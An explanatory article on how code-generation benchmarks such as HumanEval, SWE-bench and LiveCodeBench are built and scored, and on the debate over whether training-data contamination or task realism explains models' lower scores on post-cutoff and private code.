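# Testing language models on code they have not seen: post-cutoff and private projects as measures of code generation ability

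## How code generation is tested, and how test answers get into training data

Developers compare how well large language models write code using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatically checked answers. Most of the best-known benchmarks are public, as is much of the code used to train the models. A model may therefore be trained on a test task or its solution and later reproduce the answer from memory, so that its score overstates how well it would do on new work. The usual remedy is a held-out test, built from tasks or code meant to be absent from the training data. This material can be post-cutoff, meaning it first appeared after the model's training data ends, or private, meaning it has never been public. Researchers disagree about how much memory contributes to public scores and how well held-out tests correct for it.

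### Writing one function

In the older type of test, a model writes a single short function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, along with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Each problem gives the model the function's opening line and a docstring, a plain-language description of what the function should do. For example, one function must add 1 to every number in a list, and another must sum the odd numbers in even positions. The model writes the rest of the function, and a program then runs unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check its outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

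Running the code matters because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of text similarity to the reference solution.

A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next. The team therefore scored with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. They drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

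pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass. If 50 of the 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 25%. Codex reached a pass@1 of 28.8% in 2021, and solved 70.2% of the problems with 100 attempts at each.

### Resolving an issue in a real project

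Programmers spend little of their time on isolated functions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on more ordinary programming work, using 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the record of every change to them. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

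The team collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. It turned each one into a task, using the issue text as the problem statement and leaving out comments posted after work on the fix had begun, since they might reveal the solution. The starting point was the repository as it stood just before the fix. The pull request's changes to test files served as the hidden tests, and its other changes were the gold patch, the human-written code change that originally resolved the task.

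Next they ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check the fix itself. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check that a change has not broken something else. They also dropped projects that would not install and tasks whose tests depended on a name that only the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess that name. In the remaining tasks, the average issue is 195 words long, the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average gold patch is 33 lines.

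In a simple task from the algebra library SymPy, the issue reports that a function named `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that same expression and checks the result. Gold patches can also be tiny. In the web framework Django, the pattern for valid usernames accepted names ending in a line break, and the gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places.

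The model receives the issue and the repository but not the tests. The grader applies the model's patch, runs both groups of tests, and counts the task as resolved only if every test passes. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, for example, one early model edited the correct function but wrote it as if a certain setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that ran with the setting off. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved, which equals pass@1 when the model gets one attempt per task. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, resolved 1.96% of tasks.

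Most later results come from a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept 500 tasks, but some of these still had flawed tests. By early 2026, the best published resolve rate on the subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

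Better models explain only part of that climb. Claude 2 received selected files in a single prompt, whereas current models work inside a scaffold, software that lets them read files, run commands and edit code over many turns, within limits on length and cost. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such set-up, which the research group uses for its own runs. The set-up covers 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on the group's machines. It also cuts off the network and deletes all repository history that postdates the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the human fix. Evaluators can prevent this kind of leak because it happens during the test, but they cannot remove what a model has already absorbed in training.

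### How the answers reach the training data

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents and code. Developers then refine it on smaller collections in post-training. The training cutoff is the date, stated by the developer or estimated by others, after which the developer collected no more data for the model. Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close copies in the training data.

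The HumanEval team wrote all 164 problems by hand because public code already contained answers to existing problem sets. Codex was trained on code from 54 million public repositories, and more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. Writing new problems protected the benchmark until the team published them on GitHub with their solutions.

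*Benchleaking* is a recent word for benchmark answers getting into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models, meaning models after pre-training only. Each model received a few solved HumanEval problems and one to solve, with its normal stopping point disabled. Some solved the problem and then wrote out other HumanEval problems that were not in the input. A problem counted only if the model reproduced both its full description and its reference solution, ignoring differences in case and spacing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the benchmark this way and MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, against 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. One recited problem kept the original's misspelling of "example". The spread between the models suggests that a developer's care with data makes a large difference.

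SWE-bench tasks could be in training data from the start, because they were built from material that was already public. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because they were well maintained and thoroughly tested, and many model developers train on those same repositories. When OpenAI released the Verified subset, it warned that the tasks were probably in the training data of models pre-trained on internet text.

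Test answers can get into a training set even if it contains no pull requests. People who assemble code collections usually take the latest version of each project, so that models learn current functions and not abandoned ones. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that the latest version also contains every earlier fix that nobody has since removed. Any copy of Django made after the username repair has `\Z`, so a model trained on that copy has seen the repaired file before the test presents the broken one. The team checked SWE-bench Verified against The Stack v2, a very large public code collection that ends in September 2023, and found all 12 repositories and 78.9% of the gold patches there. About 3% of the benchmark's patches were no longer in the projects' own latest versions but were still in the collection, which Wu and colleagues attribute to old copies of the projects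 made by other people.

Developers also train on pull requests directly, because these records show how programmers work. The training data for *daVinci-Dev* (2026) combines issue text, commits and code changes, the same content as a SWE-bench task and its answer. Its developers removed material related to SWE-bench Verified, but it is often impossible to tell whether others do the same.

### What exposure can consist of

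The most direct leak is the exact solution, either as a patch or as repaired code in a later version of the project. In its audit, OpenAI got several leading models to reproduce the reference solutions ("gold patches") from memory. The issue text alone reveals less, but a copy of the issue page saved after the fix contains the whole discussion, including the comments deliberately left out of SWE-bench.

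A model that knows a framework's release notes can sometimes work out what a hidden test requires, even if it doesn't remember the patch. OpenAI reports an example from a Django task whose hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Knowing release notes is normal and useful for a programmer, and it gives away the answer only because the test asks for a change that has already been released.

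Near-copies elsewhere are harder to identify. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades them by how much two tasks have in common. Finding the maximum of a list and finding the largest number in an array are functionally identical. A task that also asks for the position of the maximum is nearly identical. Printing the longest string in a list and returning the longest string with ties broken alphabetically share only their logic. Calling that last grade "contamination" stretches the term considerably, because training is meant to teach models to reuse logic. For a related reason, Di and colleagues exclude trivial exercises from their counts, since tasks such as summing a list are common in tutorials.

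The loosest form is familiarity with a project. A model that has seen Django's code many times may go straight to the right file, where a newcomer would have to search. This familiarity can raise a score, but it falls outside contamination as defined above because it need not involve any test task or solution. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a project's names and layout as separate cues and disguise them by renaming and reordering the code. For memories of a particular task, they use a scale that runs from the affected file or function, through the logic of the repair, to lines of the patch or its tests.

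Recall means producing an answer, or a useful part of one, from memory of training data. Copying is only its most visible form. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao et al. (2026) trained a model on part of two benchmarks and examined its answers to two of the tasks it had been trained on. The model now wrote correct code for one task and still failed the other, but both answers had moved closer to the reference solutions. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that training on a task can change a model's answer without making it copy the reference solution or write correct code.

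### Why filters miss it and outsiders cannot check

Developers try to strip test material from their data before training, mostly by matching text. The filter that *daVinci-Dev* applied for HumanEval is typical. It joins each problem to its reference solution and lists every distinct run of 13 consecutive tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. For each training document it then computes the share of those runs that the document also contains:

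leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

where G_e is the set of runs from the test problem and G_x the set from the document. A verbatim copy scores 1. Change one token in every thirteen, though, and no run survives intact, so the ratio falls to zero while the task stays the same.

Outsiders can measure how often this happens only when developers publish their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data of one such model, Olmo 3, for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ from a test item in wording but teach what is needed to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one. For example, one exercise is to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the duplicate in the training data calls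 itself on each inner list, and the two share hardly any text. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters over the duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and none removed as much as 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Some of these duplicates are surely standard exercises that no one would want to delete, so the figures measure what the filters let through, not how much of it amounts to cheating.

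Training on reworded test problems can raise a model's score. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training on rewritten HumanEval problems raised the score of the larger of two CodeLlama models from 36.0% to 81.1%. These models are from an earlier generation, and they were deliberately trained on the test. In accidental exposure, test problems would normally make up a much smaller share of the training data.

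Exact matching can also understate how much of a benchmark is in training data. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large web collections for benchmark questions and flagged a question if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared there word for word. They flagged at most 0.61% of HumanEval and 0.2% of SWE-bench. These figures are compatible with the 78.9% that Wu and colleagues found, because Wu and colleagues searched a code archive for the code of the answers, while Xu, Liu and colleagues searched web pages for the wording of the questions. For a benchmark of bug fixes, the code of the answers matters more than the wording of the questions.

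Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models for test problems, because developers rarely disclose it. These models also return only text, without the internal probabilities that some detection methods need. Outsiders therefore have to rely on how a model behaves. If it recites a test problem that was not in its prompt, it has almost certainly trained on that problem, but failing to recite the problem does not rule out training on it.

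Someone who reads that a model resolves 80% of SWE-bench Verified wants to know how often it will succeed on code that nobody has written yet. The benchmark measures its success on old bugs, such as those in Django that volunteers fixed years ago. The gap between these two success rates depends on the exposure effect, which is the part of a score that exists only because the model trained on the test material. This effect can be small even when many tasks are contaminated, since the model might have solved many of them anyway. Jimenez and colleagues proposed a way around the problem in the original SWE-bench paper. Their method works on any Python repository, so it can keep producing tasks from issues more recent than a model's training data.

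## The first view: only code the model cannot have seen is a fair test

Some researchers and benchmark builders think fresh tasks of this kind should replace the old ones altogether. On this view, a score is evidence of coding ability only if the model cannot have trained on the tasks. On Vals AI's archived leaderboard (2026) for SWE-bench Verified, the best-known public test, Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0% on September 1, 2026, and the model in eighth place had 93.4%. By then, the human fixes for those tasks had been public for about three years or longer.

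### Why a score on seen tasks is ambiguous

A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks by skill and can recall the answers to a share r of them, and that the two are independent. Recall then adds to the score only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail:

score = p + r(1 − p)

A model that recalls no answers but can solve 80% of the tasks will score 80%. So will a model that recalls 60% of the answers and can solve half of the remaining tasks, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Running the same tasks again cannot distinguish the two models, because both will get the same score again. On tasks a model has not seen, it has no answers to recall, so the score measures only its ability to solve them. In practice, a model may remember only part of an answer, such as a file name or half a patch, but partial recall would also tend to raise the score.

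The argument is strongest when limited to the claim that a score on unseen tasks estimates p for tasks of that kind, which requires no comparison with an older benchmark. Some proponents also subtract the new score from the old one to find out how much of the old score came from recall. This works only if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, and critics of this view mostly object to the subtraction.

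Recall can also put models in the wrong order, because some developers clean their training data more carefully than others. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that companies use these scores to decide which tools to adopt, and complains that some of the scores reflect pattern matching more than capability. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset, a milder remedy than banning old tasks. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code.

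### How testers came to rely on dates

This worry is as old as the benchmarks. The Codex team wrote HumanEval by hand in 2021 so that its problems would not already be in the model's training data. In 2022 DeepMind trained AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, on older contest problems and tested it on problems published after its training data ended.

Publication dates soon became a way to detect contamination as well as to avoid it. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tried the model on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a very small sample, but larger tests showed the same pattern. GPT-4's results dropped sharply at every level of difficulty for Codeforces problems published after September 2021, when its training data ended.

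A drop like this could also occur if newer problems are harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts et al., 2023) therefore tests whether models do better on problems that appear more often on GitHub, where programmers post their solutions. If a model had learned from those posts, GitHub presence should help with problems from before the training cutoff and make no difference afterwards, a pattern that harder problems alone would not produce.

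On Codeforces problems published before GPT-4's cutoff, each step up on the GitHub measure multiplied the model's odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by 1.045, which would lift a 50% chance to about 51%. After the cutoff, this multiplier, called the odds ratio, was 1.000, with an interval from 0.986 to 1.014. The change was less clear for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose ratio went from 1.025 to 1.014. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming, neither model passed any problem published after its cutoff.

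The GitHub result is better evidence of contamination than a falling pass rate. If GitHub presence predicted success only because popular problems are easier and people post more solutions to them, it should have kept predicting success after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues could not rule out that something they had not measured changed both the problems and the pass rates over time, or that some newer problems leaked into training. They checked whether harder problems came with more test cases after the cutoff and found no sign of it.

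### LiveCodeBench gives each model its own window

These were one-off analyses of existing problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a standing benchmark of problems from regular contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each labelled with its contest date. Anyone testing a model can pick a window of dates that starts after the model's training cutoff, or at its release date if the developer has not published a cutoff. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all of them from AtCoder and LeetCode. The conference version, *LiveCodeBench* (2025), extended the set to 612 problems and the date range to August 2024.

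Contest problems suit this design because thousands of people attempt them, which exposes unclear wording, and because a program can check the answers. Jain and colleagues dropped problems that include images or accept several correct answers. They used the websites' own tests when available and otherwise had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs to generate test inputs. Problems have about 17 tests each on average, more than twice as many as in HumanEval.

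The benchmark has four types of task. One problem is to count the elements of a list whose values occur most often. In the list [1, 3, 3, 4, 4], both 3 and 4 occur twice, so the count is four.

- **Code generation:** the model reads the problem and writes the program.
- **Self-repair:** the model gets a faulty program along with the error message or failed test, and has to correct it. A faulty program here might count the most frequent values and return 2.
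- **Code execution:** the model gets a working program and the list, and has to work out what the program returns.
- **Test output prediction:** the model gets the problem and the list but no program, and has to give the right answer.

For the two types that ask for a program, the program must pass every test. All four types use pass@1, averaged over ten attempts. Models that did well on one type mostly did well on the others, and the correlations between types were at least 0.88.

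The best-known results are drops in scores on newer problems, all for models from 2023 and 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its first coding models in September 2023, according to the benchmark. The base version of the largest one, with 33 billion parameters, passed about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. The instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, did much worse on problems published after August. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published from its official training cutoff, November 2023, onwards. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

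The DeepSeek drop is hard to explain without contamination. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month to the benchmark, so monthly scores vary, but not from 60% to nothing. Scores also fell at different times for different models, each near that model's own cutoff or release, whereas a sudden increase in the difficulty of LeetCode's contests should have lowered every model's score at the same time. GPT-4-Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, before the first problem in the set, showed no comparable fall. DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023, and acknowledged that contamination was possible. Codestral's eight-point difference is much weaker evidence, because a modest change in the problems could produce it.

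The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly level for all models. One possible reason is that LeetCode solutions were more common in the training data, although the benchmark cannot show this. The 2024 version also found no drastic change for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, even though their training data ran to August 2023 and so overlapped with the first few months of problems. A model may therefore gain nothing from a problem published before its cutoff, even though it could have trained on it. The 2025 version is less clear about Claude. It lists a Claude model among those that dropped, but dates the drop to April 2024 in one place and April 2023 in another, and still reports no significant change for Claude 3.

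Jain and colleagues also compared their easy problems with HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. Base models and closed commercial models scored about the same on both, but many fine-tuned open models, meaning base models with further training, did well only on HumanEval+. The smallest of DeepSeek's instruction-tuned models, for example, passed 59.8% of HumanEval+ and 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Harder problems would have lowered every model's score, so difficulty does not explain why this group stood out. Jain and colleagues suspect that training had overfitted these models to HumanEval-style exercises at the expense of other problems, which could happen without any leaked answers.

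Restricting the test to a window of dates reduces the number of usable problems. To compare all models fairly with DeepSeek's, Jain and colleagues used only problems from September 2023 onwards, which left 349 of the 511. Even that window contained two months of problems from before GPT-4o's cutoff. Each model with a later cutoff shrinks the usable set further, until new contests add more problems.

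The original LiveCodeBench collection is probably also too easy to tell the leading models of late 2026 apart, because its builders left out problems they thought too hard for the best models of 2024. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) also uses dated problems but takes them from harder sources: Codeforces, the ICPC competition for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students. A team of Olympiad medallists labels each problem by the kind of algorithm it needs and goes through the models' failed programs line by line.

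### SWE-rebench applies the idea to whole projects

A contest problem comes with its date and grading rules, but testing a model on a bug from a real project also requires a working copy of the project as it was at the time, with all the software it depends on. For the original SWE-bench, people set up these environments by hand, which is one reason it covered only 12 projects. Doing that every month for new projects would be very expensive.

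In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud computing company Nebius automated the work. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that resolved exactly one issue, changed between 1 and 15 files and included tests, which left about 153,400 candidates.

A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, next read each project's setup files and wrote up to three recipes for installing it. When a recipe failed, the model read the error log and tried again. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after applying the human fix, much as SWE-bench had done, and discarded any task where the tests did not behave as expected. The final collection had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

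The last stage replaces the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified with a model trained on their judgements. It predicts whether an issue is clear, whether the task is difficult and whether the tests are fair. This is the weakest part of the pipeline. On 413 held-out examples, the model was right about issue clarity 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. It was right about test fairness 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the same baseline. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone.

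The benchmark built from this collection has 294 tasks from 169 repositories, and newer tasks are still being added. Other projects use the same principle, including SWE-bench-Live and the K Prize. The K Prize is a contest whose organisers collect the test issues only after entrants submit their models.

SWE-rebench also runs every model in the same scaffold. On SWE-bench, teams could submit results from their own software, with their own prompts and retries, so a better score might come from a better scaffold. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves in a simple loop, in which the model writes its reasoning and one command, sees the output, and continues until it submits a patch. Each model gets the same prompts and a context window of 128,000 tokens, unless it supports less, and attempts every task five times. The team acknowledges that a developer could probably get more out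 of its own model with a tailored scaffold, but their aim is to compare models fairly rather than to measure the best each can do.

The team marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the issues is older than the model's release. This rule is stricter than one based on the stated training cutoff, because developers normally stop collecting data some time before they release a model. It also avoids relying on the cutoff date, which outsiders cannot easily check.

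### Lower scores on fresh issues

Badertdinov and colleagues compared the resolve rates of seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. They chose models from 2024 and early 2025 because these were released after SWE-bench became public and might have been trained on it.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
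| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, and the March version of DeepSeek-V3 lost almost half its score. The newer of the two DeepSeek versions scored 4.5 points higher than the older one on the public test but no higher on the fresh one, which is what one would expect if its extra points came from exposure. On tasks from January 2025, however, the newer version was ahead by 2.6 points, so at least part of its improvement may have been real.

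The table cannot show how much of each drop was due to recall, because human reviewers had removed many unclear or unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench relied on the weak automatic check described above. The SWE-rebench site warns that scores may be lower for this reason. To separate the two causes, the team would have needed a model known not to have trained on the Verified tasks, whose drop would show the effect of difficulty alone. The paper therefore claims only that the performance of some models "might be inflated".

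Badertdinov and colleagues also compared models' scores on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April, using their own benchmark, which selected tasks the same way throughout. Only GPT-4.1 scored noticeably lower on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. Several other models released after the start of March, including the newer DeepSeek-V3, scored about the same or higher. Most of these models therefore had no visible advantage on tasks a few months older than they were, perhaps because their training data ended before those tasks appeared.

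### The leaderboard in 2026

On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February 2026, the test consisted of 57 tasks from 46 repositories. The top of the table was close:

| Model | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% |

The site gives Claude Opus 4.6 a standard error of 0.66 points, but that covers only the variation between its five runs. The choice of tasks matters far more, since Opus solved 34 of the 57 in every run and 17 in none. A different set of 57 could easily have moved its score by about six points, so differences of one or two points between the leaders mean very little. GPT-5.4's result also counts as possibly contaminated under the site's own date rule, because OpenAI released that version on March 5, after the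 tasks had appeared.

Larger gaps are more informative, and supporters of this view often cite the one between MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, and Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to the news site Aigazine. On the fresh February tasks it scored 54.6%, almost 11 points behind. That gap is only about six tasks out of 57, though, and it could have a cause other than exposure, such as a model being well tuned to the 12 projects in SWE-bench and less able elsewhere.

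Scores from different months are even harder to compare. In January 2026 Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%, a difference that the site described as substantial. A month later they scored 57.4% and 58.5%. These gains of about 14 and 21 points came from changes in the tasks and the method, not from improvements in the models. The team had removed a limit of 80 steps per attempt and dropped a worked example from the prompt. For some tasks it had also begun to give models the names of functions that the hidden tests call. The step limit may have mattered least, because when the team doubled it for GPT-5 at high effort in September 2025, the score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%.

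The leaderboard also lists finished products, whose scores show how much the scaffold can matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 58.4% with Opus 4.6 as its main model, seven points lower than the same model in the plain loop. Part of the reason may be that such tools are built to work with a person. They sometimes stop with a question for the user, which ends an automatic test without a patch. The team also switches off web search in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, to prevent them from retrieving the real fix.

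### The case for private code

A post-cutoff test constantly needs new tasks. The February 2026 tasks are new to a model whose training data ended in January, but its successor may have trained on them. When the team moves to new tasks, it stops running many older models, so the February table has no scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Readers therefore can't measure how much models improved over a year just by comparing two scores.

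Proponents of private tests say that secrecy solves this problem, because developers cannot collect code from the web if it has never been public, whatever the model's training cutoff. Testers can then give the same tasks to each new generation of models and attribute a rise in the score to improvements in the models.

One of two ways to ensure that a model has not seen the code is to keep the whole project secret. For its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from businesses that use it in their own products. The tasks include calculating taxes and billing customers correctly. Specific Labs argues that such code has a further advantage because every company has its own rules and habits that a model cannot have learned elsewhere. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, led with 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran eight combinations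 of model and scaffold eight times on each task, for a total of 640 attempts. The repeats make the results on these ten tasks more reliable, but they are little help in predicting how the models would do on other tasks.

The other way is to keep only the tasks secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Pigott published 24 of them and held back 76 to limit contamination. The held-back requests and their solutions have never been public, which protects against recall of the answers, though models may still know the projects well. This approach is cheaper than licensing a company's code and allows many more projects.

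Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the task and the relevant code to the developer's servers. Under both approaches, the tasks then stay unseen by later models only if the developer does not keep that material and train on it.

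## The second view: exposure explains little, and real projects are simply harder

Keeping tests fresh or secret takes constant work, and some researchers doubt that it changes the scores much. They think models do badly on real code whether or not they have trained on it, because real code involves difficulties that benchmark exercises leave out. On this view, testers should focus on realistic tasks, even if those tasks use old, public code.

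People who hold this view can accept that contamination is common, but they dispute how much it adds to a score. Wu and colleagues found with BenchChecker that this effect shrinks in newer models. Models also do worse on private projects than on public ones, but harder tasks could explain that gap as easily as a lack of exposure.

### RealClassEval compares old classes with new ones

To compare the two explanations, a tester needs easy exercises, real code that models have probably trained on, and real code that they have not. If exposure matters most, models should do much better on the real code they have probably seen than on the unseen real code. If realism matters most, they should do well on the exercises and badly on all the real code.

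Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, made this comparison with Python classes. A class groups related functions, called methods, with the data they work on, so it is larger than a HumanEval problem and much smaller than a project. The exercises came from ClassEval, a set of 100 classes that researchers wrote by hand in 2023. The real code is a new benchmark, RealClassEval, with 400 classes from GitHub:

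- **Seen:** 200 classes from repositories in CodeSearchNet, a public code collection from 2019 that the models have probably trained on.
- **Unseen:** 200 classes from repositories created after March 31, 2025, which is later than every training cutoff that the models' developers have stated.

The team applied the same filters to both groups. A repository needed a standard software licence, at least 10 stars (a sign of interest from other GitHub users) and at least 50 commits (recorded changes). The team also removed tutorials and projects with poor documentation or no clear structure. These filters kept 2,970 of 13,590 older repositories and 1,735 of 91,048 newer ones. The team then discarded classes that used outdated Python syntax or were too hard to run in isolation, and drew 200 of the remaining classes at random from each group.

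The model receives a skeleton of the class, with its name, method signatures and docstrings, and has to write all the missing code in one go. One skeleton comes from a Django add-on. Its first method should return the domain used to identify a web request's subdomain, and its second should attach that subdomain to the request. In the human-written version, the first method is a single line that calls `get_domain()`, a function defined elsewhere. The skeleton doesn't mention this function and the model receives no other files, so unless it memorized the project's code in training, it has to guess how the project finds its domain.

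The tests come from Pynguin, a program that generates many candidate tests and repeatedly alters them to reach code that earlier ones missed. The score is the share of tests passed, which is more lenient than pass@1. A class that passes three of its four tests scores 75%, but it would fail under pass@1.

The seven models passed 84–89% of the tests on the hand-written classes and 25–34% on the real ones. They were released between September 2024 and August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. Rahman and colleagues calculated the difference between seen and unseen classes both by pooling all the tests, which gives more weight to classes with many tests, and by averaging over classes, which weights each class equally. The table gives all figures in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number in the last two columns means the model did better on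 seen classes.

| Model | Drop from hand-written to unseen real classes (pooled) | Seen minus unseen (pooled) | Seen minus unseen (averaged over classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 57.4 | +5.6 (−0.3 to 11.3) | +4.6 (−4.3 to 13.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.0 | +1.6 (−3.7 to 7.4) | −1.1 (−9.5 to 7.6) |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | −0.7 (−6.4 to 5.1) | −6.3 (−14.0 to 2.1) |
| GPT-5 | 58.1 | −2.3 (−7.9 to 3.1) | −4.2 (−12.3 to 3.6) |
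| GPT-OSS | 58.3 | −3.9 (−9.8 to 1.6) | −9.1 (−17.5 to −0.5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.3 | +0.9 (−5.0 to 6.8) | −4.6 (−12.9 to 3.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 54.2 | +1.4 (−4.6 to 7.6) | −6.1 (−14.4 to 2.8) |

The drop from exercises to real code is at least 54 points for every model, while the difference between seen and unseen code is at most about nine points. For three models, the direction of that difference depends on how the team averaged. The only statistically significant difference is GPT-OSS's in the last column, where the model did better on unseen code. *OpenClassGen* (2025), which presents a larger collection of Python classes, also interprets the result as showing no significant gap between seen and unseen repositories.

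The models also failed in different ways on the two kinds of code. On the hand-written classes, 72% of the errors were assertion errors, meaning the code ran but gave a result the test did not expect. On real classes, most failures were crashes. Attribute errors, where code uses an attribute or method that an object doesn't have, made up 49% of errors on seen classes and 46% on unseen ones. Type errors, where code uses a value of the wrong kind, made up 22% and 24%. None of the errors were syntax errors.

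This pattern is consistent with the second view, since the models seem to have trouble with how the parts of a real program fit together, about equally often in old and new projects. Showing them related code helped only a little. When the team added the two most similar older classes to the prompt, including their code, scores on unseen classes rose by an average of 1.6 points. With some of the docstrings removed, the gain was 4.3 points.

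### How much the missing gap can prove

The result does make large-scale recall of these classes unlikely. Suppose a model could pass 30% of the tasks by skill and recall the answers to 20% of them. By the earlier formula, its score on seen code would be 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 44%, and this gain of 14 points is above the upper end of every interval in the table.

Smaller effects are harder to exclude, partly because the scores are so low. If a model scores 80% on seen code and a quarter of that comes from exposure, its score will drop by an easily noticed 20 points on unseen code. At a score of 30%, the same proportion is 7.5 points, which is about the margin of error here, so a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Rahman and colleagues would like at least 1,000 classes in each group, to have a good chance of detecting even small differences.

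Their measure also seems rather insensitive. When they removed every docstring, leaving the model only names and structure, scores fell by at most 3.1 points. In 87% of the comparisons, the class passed the same number of tests as before. Knowing what a class is supposed to do should help a programmer a lot. If that information barely changes the score, remembering part of the original code might barely change it either.

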